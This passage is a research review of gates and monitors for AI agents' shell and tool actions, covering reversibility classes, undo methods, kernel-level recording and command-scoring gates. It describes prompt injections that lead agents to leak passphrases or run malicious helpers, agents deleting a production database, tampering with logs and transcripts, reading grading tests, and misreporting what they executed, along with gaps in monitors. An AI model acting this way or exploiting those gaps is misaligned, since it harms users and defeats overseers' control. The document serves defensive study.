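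Now suppose the agent also deleted the log. The operator compares Friday's database with the backup and finds 300 account numbers that differ. Of these, 260 are genuine changes by customers who switched banks that week, and 40 are false. Restoring all 300 would undo the genuine changes, and restoring none would leave the false ones. The backup is intact and the operator still has permission to use it, but the operator can't tell which rows to restore. It could telephone all 300 customers, which makes the recovery R3, but it still wouldn't know the correct account number for anyone it couldn't reach.

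If the agent had instead altered the log to list 40 of the genuine changes, the operator would overwrite correct numbers, leave the false ones in place and believe the repair was finished.

The Monday change was reversible when the agent made it, and became harder to reverse only when a second command deleted the log. A gate that classifies each command separately will miss this effect. When a command deletes a log, the gate should classify it based on every change the log would have helped to repair.

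### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. It puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. They prepared these labels with AI assistance and still call them drafts.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. About half of the ratings (75) matched the registry's, 67 were higher, and six were lower. The check was hardly independent, since Sufi was one of the paper's two authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

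Agreement also varies widely by class. The review deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, although these are rare. Weighting each class by its share of the registry gives agreement of about 74%, because most tools only read and the reviewer mostly accepted those labels. Of the 31 tools that the registry labels R1, or restorable, the reviewer kept only one in that class and moved the other 30 to higher classes. Mistakes in R1 matter more than elsewhere because it is the class in which an agent may change something without asking. Some of these disagreements come from different assumptions about who can carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change, neither of which can be determined from a tool's name.

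### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what a gate based on the classes would have done in 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ²-bench. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is several generations old. The benchmark had planted a prompt injection in 949 of them, and the other 1,209 were ordinary tasks.

The gate included a session guard. Once an agent had read any data, the guard assigned R4 to every later action that could send data out, unless the operator had listed the destination as allowed. The injected goal succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link the success to a particular action in 29 of them.

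| Rule | Linked attack actions that would have triggered a question, out of 29 | Questions in the 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Treat web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard gets a perfect score because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible way of sending data out. Without that decision, the gate does no better than a rule that requires confirmation before every write. The replay supports closely monitoring web requests after an agent has read private data, but gives little reason to think that five classes would catch more attacks than two.

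With the gate, only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without triggering a question. The replay can't show what would have happened after a question, because nobody answered it and the recorded agent carried on.

### When undoing one change destroys another

In the paper's most useful experiments, Waghmare and Sufi made small changes to files, git repositories and databases, then tried to undo them. In some tests, another person's legitimate work followed the agent's change. The table shows what went wrong with the simplest way of undoing each change.

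| The agent's action | The situation | Result of the simple undo |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | Someone later edits another paragraph | Restoring the saved file erases the later edit, in 4 of 4 tests |
| Makes a git commit | A contributor then makes another commit | The undo takes the contributor's commit off the branch and leaves the agent's, in 2 of 2 |
| Creates a database table | Someone then adds a row to it | Deleting the table erases the row, in 2 of 2 |
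| Makes a git commit | A merge was in progress | The files return, but git loses its record of the merge, in 2 of 2 |

After the table was deleted, the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A test that only compared the two states would have counted this as a perfect recovery, even though somebody had lost work. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test should check both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

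More careful methods did better. A three-way merge, which compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one whenever they were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. For a database row, another method restored the old value only if the row still contained the agent's value, which protected any later change.

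They also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The browsers ran under somewhat different conditions, so this isn't a fair comparison between them, but it is another case where the same action was reversible in one setup and not in another.

These tests were small, used invented data, and looked for problems that the researchers already suspected. They show that a simple undo can destroy later work, but not how often it does. The researchers also made the changes one at a time, so the tests don't cover a colleague typing while the restoration runs.

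### Snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of the state before an action. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system in which a component called Chronicle takes snapshots automatically. Before the system overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, Chronicle copies the existing contents and metadata to a place the agent can't modify. By default, it keeps up to 100 snapshots for up to 30 days, and the user can restore one with a command.

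Fokou's claim that no action "within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible" is too strong, even with that qualification. An agent that overwrote a file with every command, at the median pace of the agents on the Harvard cluster, would fill the 100 snapshot slots in about half an hour, and the oldest snapshots would presumably start to disappear. The system also doesn't examine the contents of scripts before running them, so it may not identify which files a script is about to change. Fokou tested how well the system blocks attacks, how often it blocks harmless actions and how much delay it adds, but not how well it recovers.

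Git does not provide complete snapshots, though developers may assume it does. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran five scripted failures three times each and compared ways of undoing them. Git's ordinary restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences, mostly because they ignore untracked files, and the task could not resume in any of the 15 trials. Deleting the untracked files as well allowed the task to resume in 12 trials. The other three failed because git had not restored a file's permissions.

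Agents that keep memory between sessions can rarely roll it back. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call rollback "the rarest capability" in *Always-On Agents*, which examined 435 works on agents with lasting state and found more attention to storing and retrieving that state than to recovering it.

### Compensating actions

When nobody can restore the old state, a second action may make up for the first. A company can send a correction after a mistaken email, or cancel a booking and pay the fee. Database designers have used this idea since the 1980s in a pattern called the saga, which splits a long job into steps and gives each a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

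Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for the compensating actions before the agent acts. A person first describes how each tool's effects can be undone and how much is lost in the process. When the agent proposes an action, the gate assembles a sequence of undo steps and gives each a score φ between 0 and 1. The score of the whole sequence π is that of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π.

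An exact undo can score 1. If cancelling a booking loses 30% of its value, that step scores at most 0.7, which is below the gate's threshold of 0.80, so the gate refuses the booking. A single step that nobody can undo reduces the whole sequence's score to 0.

Kang and colleagues call the sequence a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed. The gate also made many agents less useful. It raised the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type, and the two strongest models did worse in five of their six combinations. The score measures completed tasks and reflects little of the harm prevented, so the experiment shows the drawbacks of this approach more clearly than its benefits.

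### Delaying effects until a check passes

Snapshots and compensating actions both repair damage after it has happened. A transaction, another idea from databases, delays the effects of a series of actions until a check has passed. If the check fails, the system discards all the effects. Cordon applies transactions to agents.

Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating an outage. It reads a log that contains an API key, summarises the log, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each action looks reasonable by itself, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon handles the task as follows:

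1. It writes the note to a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent can read the note there, but the real files don't change.
2. It puts the message in an outbox without sending it.
3. It records that the summary came from the log and the message from the summary.
4. It checks the whole task against the user's request, the agent's authority and the operator's policy.
5. If the check passes, it copies the note into the real workspace and sends the message. Otherwise it discards both.

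Cordon tracks where the text came from, so it can stop the message even if the key no longer appears in it word for word. Cordon can't take back a message it has sent. It can only record what happened so that someone can compensate for it.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An agent without protection carried out the harmful effect every time. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late, while Cordon caught all 45 in time. The perfect result is less impressive because the researchers designed the tasks around risks that appear only when several actions combine, and they adapted the rival defences themselves. Cordon had a moderate effect on performance. When a user approved every request, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, and Cordon did not measurably reduce success on two standard sets of harmless tasks.

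Neither Chen and colleagues nor Fokou report results for the four harms separately. The next table is an inference from how the methods work.

| Harm | Snapshots | Compensating actions | Transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | No help, since the file hasn't changed | Revocation makes the copy useless but doesn't recall data | Can stop a message from carrying the credential out, but the agent has still read it |
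| Lateral movement | Help only on machines that have them | The operator can replace credentials, but other machines' owners must do their own repairs | Can stop the first connection, but not what happens on a machine outside the system |
| Persistence | Restore the changed file or schedule if the copy predates the change | Removing the task works if it hasn't run | Discard the planted change before it takes effect |
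| Log tampering | Restore older entries, but not those written since the copy | Nothing replaces a lost entry | Discard the deletion, if the log is among the files the system controls |

Transactions seem to work best against persistence. In one of Cordon's tests, a routine-looking helper command tried to add data to a file that controls remote logins. The text of the command didn't reveal this, but the change appeared in the shadow copy, and Cordon discarded it. There may still be gaps, because Cordon saves time by leaving git's private folder out of its snapshots. Git stores its hooks there, so it is unclear how Cordon would treat a planted hook.

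None of these methods was certain to save the PocketOS database. Chronicle copies local files, but the database was on Railway's servers. Railway's API offered no action to undo the deletion. Cordon blocks network access for commands by default, which would have stopped the request, but a company that runs its software on Railway might well have allowed Railway's address. Railway's own 48-hour wait also delays an effect, and it works whichever program sends the request, as long as somebody notices within two days.

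## What can a gate observe before a command runs?

Railway's 48-hour wait lets an owner cancel a deletion after it is requested, but a gate has to decide before the command runs. It can observe the text of the command, some facts about the process that will run it, and perhaps a history of the agent's earlier actions. Much of the behavior that would settle whether to allow the command, such as which files it opens and where it sends them, happens only once it is running.

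### Which features exist in time

The agent's software has the text of a command before the shell fills in the variables. If a variable that should name a folder to delete is empty, as sometimes happened on the Harvard cluster, the text is the same as when the variable is set correctly. Only the version that the operating system receives shows that the command will delete something much larger.

A gate in the agent's software can observe the conversation but not the final command. A gate in the operating system can observe the final command, but without the conversation that led to it.

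| Feature | What it is | What records it | Does it exist before the command runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command text | The line the agent asks the shell to run | Agent software | Yes |
| Context | The user's request, the conversation, and the agent's description of the command | Agent software | Yes |
| Program | The file the operating system loads | Process creation | Yes, at the last moment. Before that, agent software can only infer it |
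| Arguments | The words the program receives, after the shell has filled in the variables | Process creation | Yes, at the last moment |
| Parent and ancestry | The process that started this one, and the chain behind it | Process creation | Yes |
| User and privileges | The account the process runs as, and what that account may do | Process creation and kernel | Yes, but a running program can sometimes gain privileges |
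| Working directory | The folder the process starts in | Agent software and process creation | Yes, but the program can change it |
| Child processes | Other programs that the command starts | Process creation | No. Each one appears when it starts |
| Files | What the execution reads, changes, renames or deletes | Kernel | No, though an argument may name a file |
| Network connections | Which machines the execution contacts | Kernel | No, though an argument may name an address |
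| Result | The output, and whether the program reported an error | Agent software and kernel | No |

An argument that names a file is a good hint that the program will open it, but programs also open many files that are not named in their arguments. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless example in which an agent had to find fabricated references in a bibliography. The agent's log shows a short piece of code as a single action, but the system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, show that this code connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of academic publications, to look up seven titles.

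The files and connections a command produces appear too late for a gate to judge that command, but the gate can use them to judge the next one. A gate with a record of the session can treat an upload differently if the agent has just read a private key. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard did this using the agent's tool calls. A gate needs a recorder in the operating system to do the same for everything that happens inside a script.

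### Recording in the kernel

On Linux, such recorders often use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel without modifying it. The kernel first checks that each program can't run forever or access memory it shouldn't. The administrator then attaches the program to a hook, a point that the kernel passes whenever a particular event occurs, such as the start of a process or the end of a file read, and the kernel runs the program each time. The program can note which process, user and file the event involves, remember a small amount of information between events, and send records to software outside the kernel for analysis.

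None of this requires the agent's cooperation. An agent with an ordinary account can't switch it off, though it could if it gained control of the kernel.

A recorder can trace a process back through its parents to the agent that started the chain. It has to record each parent-child link when the child starts, because the parent may exit within milliseconds and the operating system eventually reuses its process ID. Even a complete record of these links misses the connection when one process passes work to another through a file. If an agent writes a script and a scheduler runs it an hour later, the new process's parent is the scheduler.

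Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, close this gap by marking files as well as processes. Their system marks the agent's own process and passes the mark on by four rules:

1. A child process inherits its parent's mark, and a process keeps its mark when it loads a different program.
2. A file receives the mark when a marked process writes to it, and keeps it under a new name.
3. A process receives the mark when it reads a marked file.
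4. A parent receives the mark when its marked child ends.

In a test of the rules, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate program, which the agent hadn't started, then read the file and wrote to a log. Both versions of Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs on each of two machines. Langfuse, a product that records what agent software reports about itself, captured the agent's own steps but not what the separate program did.

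The chain was built to exercise the rules, so the perfect score shows only that marks spread as intended. A program that reads one marked file becomes marked, as does everything it writes afterwards and eventually its parent. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth rule can link processes that exchanged no data. On a busy server, marks could spread so widely over a few weeks that they would mean very little.

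Agent-Warden's recording adds little overhead. In a test that started processes and read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times, it increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5% and processor time spent in the operating system by 0.6% to 3.7%. However, it doesn't record network connections and misses some less common ways of reading a file.

Agent-Warden also can't stop anything, and leaves blocking to future work. It records a file operation only after the operation has succeeded, so that failed attempts don't create false links. This is sensible for an investigator, but a gate needs to act before the operation. A mark already on a script would still be useful to a gate when another program is about to run that script.

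AgentSpy, the system that counted the Crossref connections, observes more. It runs an agent in a disposable virtual machine and records the commands, files and network addresses used by the agent and the processes it starts. It checks each system call against fixed security rules, such as bans on opening private keys or contacting addresses the task doesn't need. Bühler and colleagues tested these rules on skills that directed the agent to a harmful script. The agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those 18.

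The record also showed behavior that an operator would have missed by checking only whether the agents' work was correct. The researchers looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. In six of them, an agent had read the tests used to grade it, and in two it had run the benchmark's own solution.

AgentSpy caused no significant slowdown in any of 12 comparisons. But the agents' running times varied so much that ten runs with AgentSpy and ten without could have revealed only a large slowdown, so how much it slows agents is uncertain.

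AgentSpy lets an attack run to the end inside a virtual machine so that an operator can audit a skill before using it. A gate could use the results of such a run, as long as the script behaves the same way outside the virtual machine.

Of the three systems, only *OAMAC* (Mohammed and Orak, 2026) can refuse an action. It is a general Linux security system, unrelated to AI. It attaches eBPF programs to security hooks that the kernel calls before a sensitive operation. It labels each process by origin (physical, remote or service), based on the process's terminal and ancestors, and child processes inherit the label. When the researchers logged in remotely with full administrator rights, the kernel denied them access to protected system settings, but the same commands worked from a terminal on the machine itself.

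Mohammed and Orak report no noticeable slowdown in ordinary use, but they did not measure it. Their strictest rules prevented OAMAC's own loader from restarting, because the loader runs as a service. An administrator at the machine has to lift the rules during the restart.

OAMAC's labels would need to change to be of much use with agents. An agent started from a terminal on a developer's own laptop would presumably count as physical, the most trusted label. A separate label for agents and their descendants would be more useful, and it seems feasible, since the researchers on the Harvard cluster identified agents' processes by ancestry too. A gate could use such a label to tell that a command came from an agent, but not whether the command is harmful.

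OAMAC's checks also happen after the command has started. If a script deletes a folder and then tries to open a protected file, the kernel can refuse to open the file, but the folder is already gone.

### Why intent is missing

To enforce permissions, an operating system has to identify the user a process runs as and the file it requests. It doesn't need the reason for the request, so it doesn't record one.

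*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes AScope, a system that matches kernel events with the agents' messages and tool calls, links them into sequences, and uses a language model to judge whether each suspicious sequence fits the user's request. This took between 52 and 197 seconds for a scenario with about 2,000 log entries, depending on the model. That is fast enough to be useful in an investigation, but too slow for a gate that has to hold up ordinary commands, and most of the sequence would have happened by then anyway.

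Even knowing the agent's intent might not be enough. Bühler and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site without authorisation. The agent already had the correct data on its own machine and uploaded it only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In a record of system calls, the upload would look much like data theft, and it made the data public whatever the agent's purpose. It would be more useful for a gate to know whether the user authorised the effect, but the process record doesn't show that either.

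AScope infers what the user wanted partly from the agent's declared plan, but there are several reasons not to rely on an agent's own account of what a command is for.

The agent may not know what a command does. In another of Bühler and colleagues' examples, a skill's instructions include running a script before finishing the report. The agent's log records one successful tool call, but the system calls show that the script opened a private login key and connected to an outside address. If the agent described the command as a routine refresh, it would be repeating the skill's description.

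The agent's explanation may also come from an attacker. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated finance, consulting and legal work in folders shared by several colleagues. In one task, an attacker had planted a note saying that archive rules required the project's passphrase to be saved in a shared folder. GLM 5.3 Flash saved it there and explained that its instructions required this. The explanation probably gave the model's real reason, but that reason came from the attacker's note.

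An operator may not be able to read the agent's reasoning, because some model providers return it encrypted. Agents can also alter their transcripts, as agents at OpenAI did.

An agent's explanation is more informative when it counts against the agent. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so a gate with access to that reasoning would have had good grounds to stop them. An innocent explanation deserves much less weight, because a harmful command can easily come with one.

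### Identical features, different outcomes

Suppose the gate's record is complete and accurate. It may still not determine whether a command is harmful, for four reasons.

Legitimate and harmful work often use the same commands. An administrator creates an account on a server for a new colleague, and an intruder creates one to keep access. Both can run the same program with the same privileges and the same arguments, apart from the account name. Mohammed and Orak note that attackers who have got into a machine often use its ordinary administrative interfaces, which makes them hard to tell from administrators.

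When a command runs a script, its effect depends on what the script contains. Suppose a team's `tidy` script deletes temporary files, and somebody edits it to also delete drafts older than a week. The command's text, user, folder and parent process are the same as before the edit. The gate could read the script beforehand, which works for a short plain-text script but is much harder with a compiled program or a script that downloads its instructions when it starts.

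Commands that are harmless individually may cause harm in sequence. For example, an agent saves the guest list for a party in a folder, and an hour later it publishes the folder on the team's website. Each command is routine, but together they publish the guest list. Cai and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an email with hidden instructions leads one agent to look up staff addresses and another to send those staff a phishing message. Looking up addresses and sending internal emails are also routine in companies.

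All four of AgentSpy's misses were of this kind. The harmful script had added a second destination to a project's git settings, where a later upload could send the code. Developers also add destinations for good reasons, and no upload followed during the test, so a rule that examines one system call at a time had no basis for flagging the script.

Finally, the same command can do different things in test and in production. Restarting a web server may interrupt service for paying customers in production, while the same restart in test affects no customers. The command text can be identical because developers often keep the server's address in a settings file so that their scripts work in both places. A gate could read that file, but it would also need an up-to-date list of which servers are in production. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database mistook its target for the test environment,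 and a gate with no better information could have made the same mistake.

This last problem also limits test runs. A script that is harmless in a virtual machine may do damage on the real server, where the files and credentials can be different.

### The probability of harm

The limit has a simple mathematical form. Let x be all the features the gate has for an execution. Let Y be 1 if the execution is harmful and 0 if it is not. The most that any gate can know about the outcome is

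P(Y = 1 | x),

the probability that an execution is harmful, given that it has the features x. If every execution with those features is harmless, the probability is 0 and the gate can safely allow them all. If some are harmful and others are not, the gate has no way to tell them apart, because it has used up everything that distinguishes them.

An agent might use a company's backup account to copy customer records to a shared storage folder. Usually an administrator has asked for a backup, but occasionally someone has planted a note with instructions to make exactly the same copy so that a dishonest employee can download it. The program, arguments, parent process, user, directory, files and connections are the same in both cases, so even a perfect recording of the execution, made afterwards, would not distinguish the theft from the backup.

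Suppose the company has logged 100,000 executions, of which 100 were harmful. The features x appear in 1,000 executions: 990 backups and 10 thefts. The probability of harm is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(x | Y = 1) × P(Y = 1) / P(x) = 0.1 × 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.01.

These features are suspicious because they appear in 10% of harmful executions but only about 1% of harmless ones. Yet harmful executions are so rare that 99 out of 100 executions with these features are backups.

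The gate can allow all 1,000 executions and let 10 thefts through, or stop all 1,000 and block 990 backups. If it stops half of them at random, it will let about five thefts through and block about 495 backups. The best choice depends on how much a theft and a blocked backup would each harm the company. Putting a more capable model inside the gate wouldn't change these options, because it could estimate the 1% theft rate more accurately but couldn't identify which executions were the thefts.

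A new feature can help. Suppose the gate also checks the company's schedule to see whether a backup was due.

| Executions with features x | Backups | Thefts | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| A backup was due | 980 | 1 | 0.1% |
| No backup was due | 10 | 9 | 47% |

The gate can now catch nine of the ten thefts by referring 19 executions to a person. The information that made this possible came from the backup schedule rather than from the process. The improvement may not last, because an attacker who learns the schedule can wait until a backup is due.

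Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so an operator has to estimate them from past executions, and few companies will have ten labelled thefts with the same features. The limit matters far more for some commands than for others. Listing the files in a folder is almost always harmless, so a gate can allow it without checking a calendar.

### Inspections that came too late

Reading a script before it runs is another way to give the gate a new feature. Yang and colleagues describe three runs in which an agent examined a program, or tried to, but the examination couldn't prevent the harm. In each run, the user had asked the agent to use a prepared helper program, not knowing that an attacker had replaced it.

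Claude Opus 5 ran a helper program while comparing prices of electric vehicles. The helper was a compiled Python file, which has to be translated into readable instructions before it can be inspected. Opus requested the run and the translation in the same message, so by the time it read the translation and raised the alarm, the helper had already downloaded and run a second script. Opus received full marks for the price comparison.

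Claude Sonnet 5 had a helper written in ordinary Python, which it could have read at any time. It ran the helper in message 9, read the code in message 24, and warned in message 28 that the code forwarded a one-time password by email. In its final answer, it said it had not executed the forwarding code, since it had never loaded the mail tool. But the mailbox contained the forwarded email. The helper had contacted the mail service itself, so Sonnet's own tool calls did not show that the email had been sent.

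During a legal task, GPT-6 Astra tried to read a compiled helper as text and got an error message. It then ran the helper, and the attack succeeded.

Yang and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how often agents make such mistakes. The researchers also report runs in which inspection worked. In one, Opus 5 read a Python helper before running it, found that it forwarded a one-time password, and refused to use it. For every model and type of attack compared, harmful helpers in readable Python succeeded no more often than compiled ones. Each combination was tested only five times, but the pattern makes sense if agents tend to refuse harmful code when they can read it.

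A gate in the agent's software could have enforced the right order in all three runs. It would hold back the request to run a program until an inspection had finished, and ask a person if the inspection failed. It would also have to make sure that the program it runs is the one it inspected, because in some of Yang and colleagues' other tests, a hidden process waited for the agent to read a file and then replaced it.

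## How well do process-level features separate harmful commands from harmless ones?

A gate's detection rate is the share of harmful commands it stops, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless commands it stops or refers to a person. Neither rate means much alone, since a gate that stops everything has a perfect detection rate. Researchers published both rates for several gates in 2026, but those gates mostly use a command's text and the files it names. The best evidence on other process-level features, such as the parent process, comes from a study of security alerts on Windows computers.

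### How CARE scores a command

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that receives the text of one shell command and enough information about the file system to work out which files the text refers to. The gate doesn't receive the user's request, the conversation or any earlier command.

CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form, because the same command can take many forms. It unwraps commands nested inside others, tidies quotation marks and decodes simple encodings without running anything.

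It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Program.** A program that only reads files scores 0, one that transfers data over a network scores 0.40, and one that schedules tasks scores 0.80. Some options raise the score.
- **Path.** Reading an ordinary system settings file scores 0.10 and changing it scores 0.70. A file of login keys scores 0.85 either way.
- **Pattern.** CARE compares the command with 139 known dangerous patterns, 92 of them based on ATT&CK.
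- **Structure.** The score rises if, for example, the command passes one program's output to another program that will execute it.

The total is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure.

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and stops one that scores 0.35 or more. Commands in between go to a third step, where CARE stops any with strong evidence against them, such as access to a file of login keys. It sends the rest to a language model, along with their scores and instructions to refuse if in doubt.

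Suppose an agent copies a folder of finished code to another server. The program scores 0.40 because it uses the network, and the pattern scores 0.75 because intruders also copy files between machines. The other two scores are 0, so the total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for an automatic stop. In Liu and colleagues' example, the model allowed the copy. The total is a rule of thumb, so 0.345 doesn't mean a 34.5% chance of harm.

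### CARE's results

The main test had 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. Most of the dangerous ones came from two public collections of attack commands, and most of the safe ones came from a 2018 collection of ordinary shell commands. Liu and colleagues tuned CARE on other commands from the same collections, and excluded from the test any command built from the same template as a tuning command.

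| Version | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 220 | Safe commands stopped, out of 329 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the language model | 167 (75.9%) | 3 (0.91%) | 2.32 ms |
| Without the language model | 167 (75.9%) | 6 (1.82%) | 0.34 ms |

The model evaluated only 23 commands and released three, all harmless copies between servers. A delay of two milliseconds is negligible for an agent, and 99% of commands took less than about 50 milliseconds.

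Liu and colleagues also tried other thresholds without the model. When they lowered the score at which CARE stops a command from 0.15 to 0.10, it caught 213 attacks but also stopped 76 safe commands. So 46 attacks and 70 safe commands scored between 0.10 and 0.15, and no threshold in that range could separate them well. The information needed to separate them may not be in the text, since the same features can accompany both harm and ordinary work.

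CARE stopped 35 of the 38 commands that involved credentials and 18 of the 24 that set up persistence. The test had no category for lateral movement or log tampering.

CARE did much worse on commands from other sources. One set contained 69 attacks that misuse ordinary Unix programs, and another contained 123 commands from an archive of published exploits. The published scores imply that CARE caught 41 of the first set (59%) and 66 of the second (54%). It also stopped 13.0% and 8.1% of the safe commands paired with them, around 9 to 14 times the rate in the main test. This was a hard test, because Liu and colleagues had chosen the safe commands for variety and some contained words that look dangerous. But a company's own commands will also differ from the ones CARE's designers used.

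Liu and colleagues also measured harm more directly by running 600 attack commands, written by a language model, in an isolated container. Without a gate, 449 succeeded. CARE without its model reduced this to 224, but the full version let 315 succeed. The model CARE used to judge the commands was the same one that had written them, which Liu and colleagues think may explain why it released so many.

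### AgentTrust

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a similar gate with 170 rules, which also covers actions such as network requests and database queries. The gate can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or refer it for review. It reached the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 invented test situations. It allowed 5.4% of the actions it should have blocked, sometimes with a warning, and flagged or stopped 2.3% of the harmless ones. The median delay was 1.72 milliseconds.

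These figures look better than CARE's but deserve less confidence, because Yang used the 300 situations to develop the rules and assigned the correct answers alone. An early version with 22 rules was right in 44.3% of these situations, and the next, with 68 rules, was right in 94.0%. Some of that gain is surely real, but a developer who writes rules for known test cases will score well on those cases even if the rules don't work elsewhere. In a second test of 630 situations, AgentTrust was right in 95.4%. Yang added rules for situations that the gate had missed, kept those situations in the test, and therefore doesn't claim that the result shows performance on unseen cases.

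Text-based lists of forbidden commands are incomplete. In Yang's first test, a list of 50 patterns missed 88.4% of the actions it should have blocked.

Yang also tried having AgentTrust ask a language model about every action that the rules didn't block and take the more severe of the two verdicts, so the model could only make a verdict stricter. The share of missed actions fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but false blocks and warnings rose from 2.3% to 9.0%, and the median delay grew to about 1.5 seconds. CARE's model reduced false blocks because CARE asks it only about commands that it would otherwise stop, so the model can release those commands but can't stop any others. Whether a model makes a gate more cautious therefore depends largely on which commands it reviews.

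### When a request for approval counts as granted

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate inside a larger system. One part drafts an action, another decides whether to approve it, a third runs only approved actions, and a fourth reviews the records. An approval covers the exact bytes of a file and works once, so an agent can't have a harmless file approved and then replace it.

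Jing tested the system on Windows with 313 cases. The table shows the results for 117 attacks that disguised a harmful command and for 54 ordinary tasks.

| Protection | Attacks permitted, out of 117 | Ordinary tasks refused, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Rules about the command's text | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full gate and approval system | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

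All six refusals came from the sandbox, which allowed changes in fewer folders than the gate did.

The last row rests partly on a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also sent 94 of the attack commands to the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. This is close to the simulated 7.7%, but none of the five had been predicted to succeed in the simulation, so the similar totals are weak support for it. A better test compared the same 88 commands with the real sandbox on and off. Of these, 45 were blocked only when the sandbox was on, and none were blocked only when it was off.

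Jing's gate can also answer "ask", which means a person has to approve the action. The figures in the table count these requests as granted, because an agent working alone might approve its own request. Jing also defines a stricter count, not used for the main results, in which the action doesn't run if nobody has granted the request. Using that count could not raise the number of permitted attacks or lower the number of ordinary tasks refused.

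The effect of this choice is clearest in another of Jing's experiments, which gave three language models written instructions to seek approval for dangerous actions and had them judge 150 cases five times each. GPT-6 Astra permitted 100% of the dangerous cases if requests for approval count as granted. Across all cases, including harmless ones, it chose to execute 67.3% of the time and to ask for approval 32.7% of the time. A person might have refused some of those requests, so the 100% describes an agent with nobody supervising it.

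The same rule makes a cautious model seem easier to work with than it would be. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused none of the 30 harmless cases by this count, but it asked for confirmation in 62.7% of its answers about them. An operator comparing gates should ask for results with every confirmation request granted and with every one denied.

### Parents and prevalence

CARE and AgentTrust make little use of the process that would run the command. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike trained a language model to sort Windows alerts into malicious and benign. These alerts contain much more information about the process. Each can include the command line, the program's name and location, the same details for its parent and grandparent processes, and the program's prevalence, which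 is how often CrowdStrike has seen the file at that customer and at all its customers.

Human analysts had labelled the alerts, which came from 11 consecutive weeks. Khanna and colleagues trained the model on the first eight weeks, adjusted it on the next two and tested it on 42,686 alerts from the final week. It was right on 82.6% of them. The best general-purpose model without this training, Claude Opus 4.6, was right on 66.6% of a sample of 1,000 alerts.

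In one serious alert, the sensor reported that a program might have planted code in another. The model correctly judged the alert to be benign. The program was PowerPoint, its parent was a Windows service that normally starts it, and the PowerPoint file was common at that customer and among all of CrowdStrike's customers. These details were stronger evidence that the activity was harmless than the command line alone would have been.

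Prevalence and similar numbers may provide much of the information. In an early experiment, an automatic search for better instructions produced fixed rules, such as calling an alert benign if prevalence was at least 70. These rules reached 87.5% accuracy on the two adjustment weeks, almost the same as the fully trained model's 87.7%. Khanna and colleagues rejected the rules because they were brittle and their explanations didn't help analysts.

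Prevalence probably wouldn't work as well for agents. A single operator can't count files across thousands of other companies, and an agent that writes new scripts all day produces harmless files that nobody has seen before. When a gate has to decide, it would also lack some of the other evidence that the alerts could include, such as notes from expert analysts and a record of what the sensor had already done to the process.

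CrowdStrike wanted to close alerts without human review when confidence that they were benign was high. A second model estimated that confidence, and the researchers chose a threshold at which 98.0% of the alerts closed in the adjustment weeks were benign. In the test week, no more than a few weeks later, only 90.8% were benign, so nearly one in ten of the alerts closed automatically would have been malicious.

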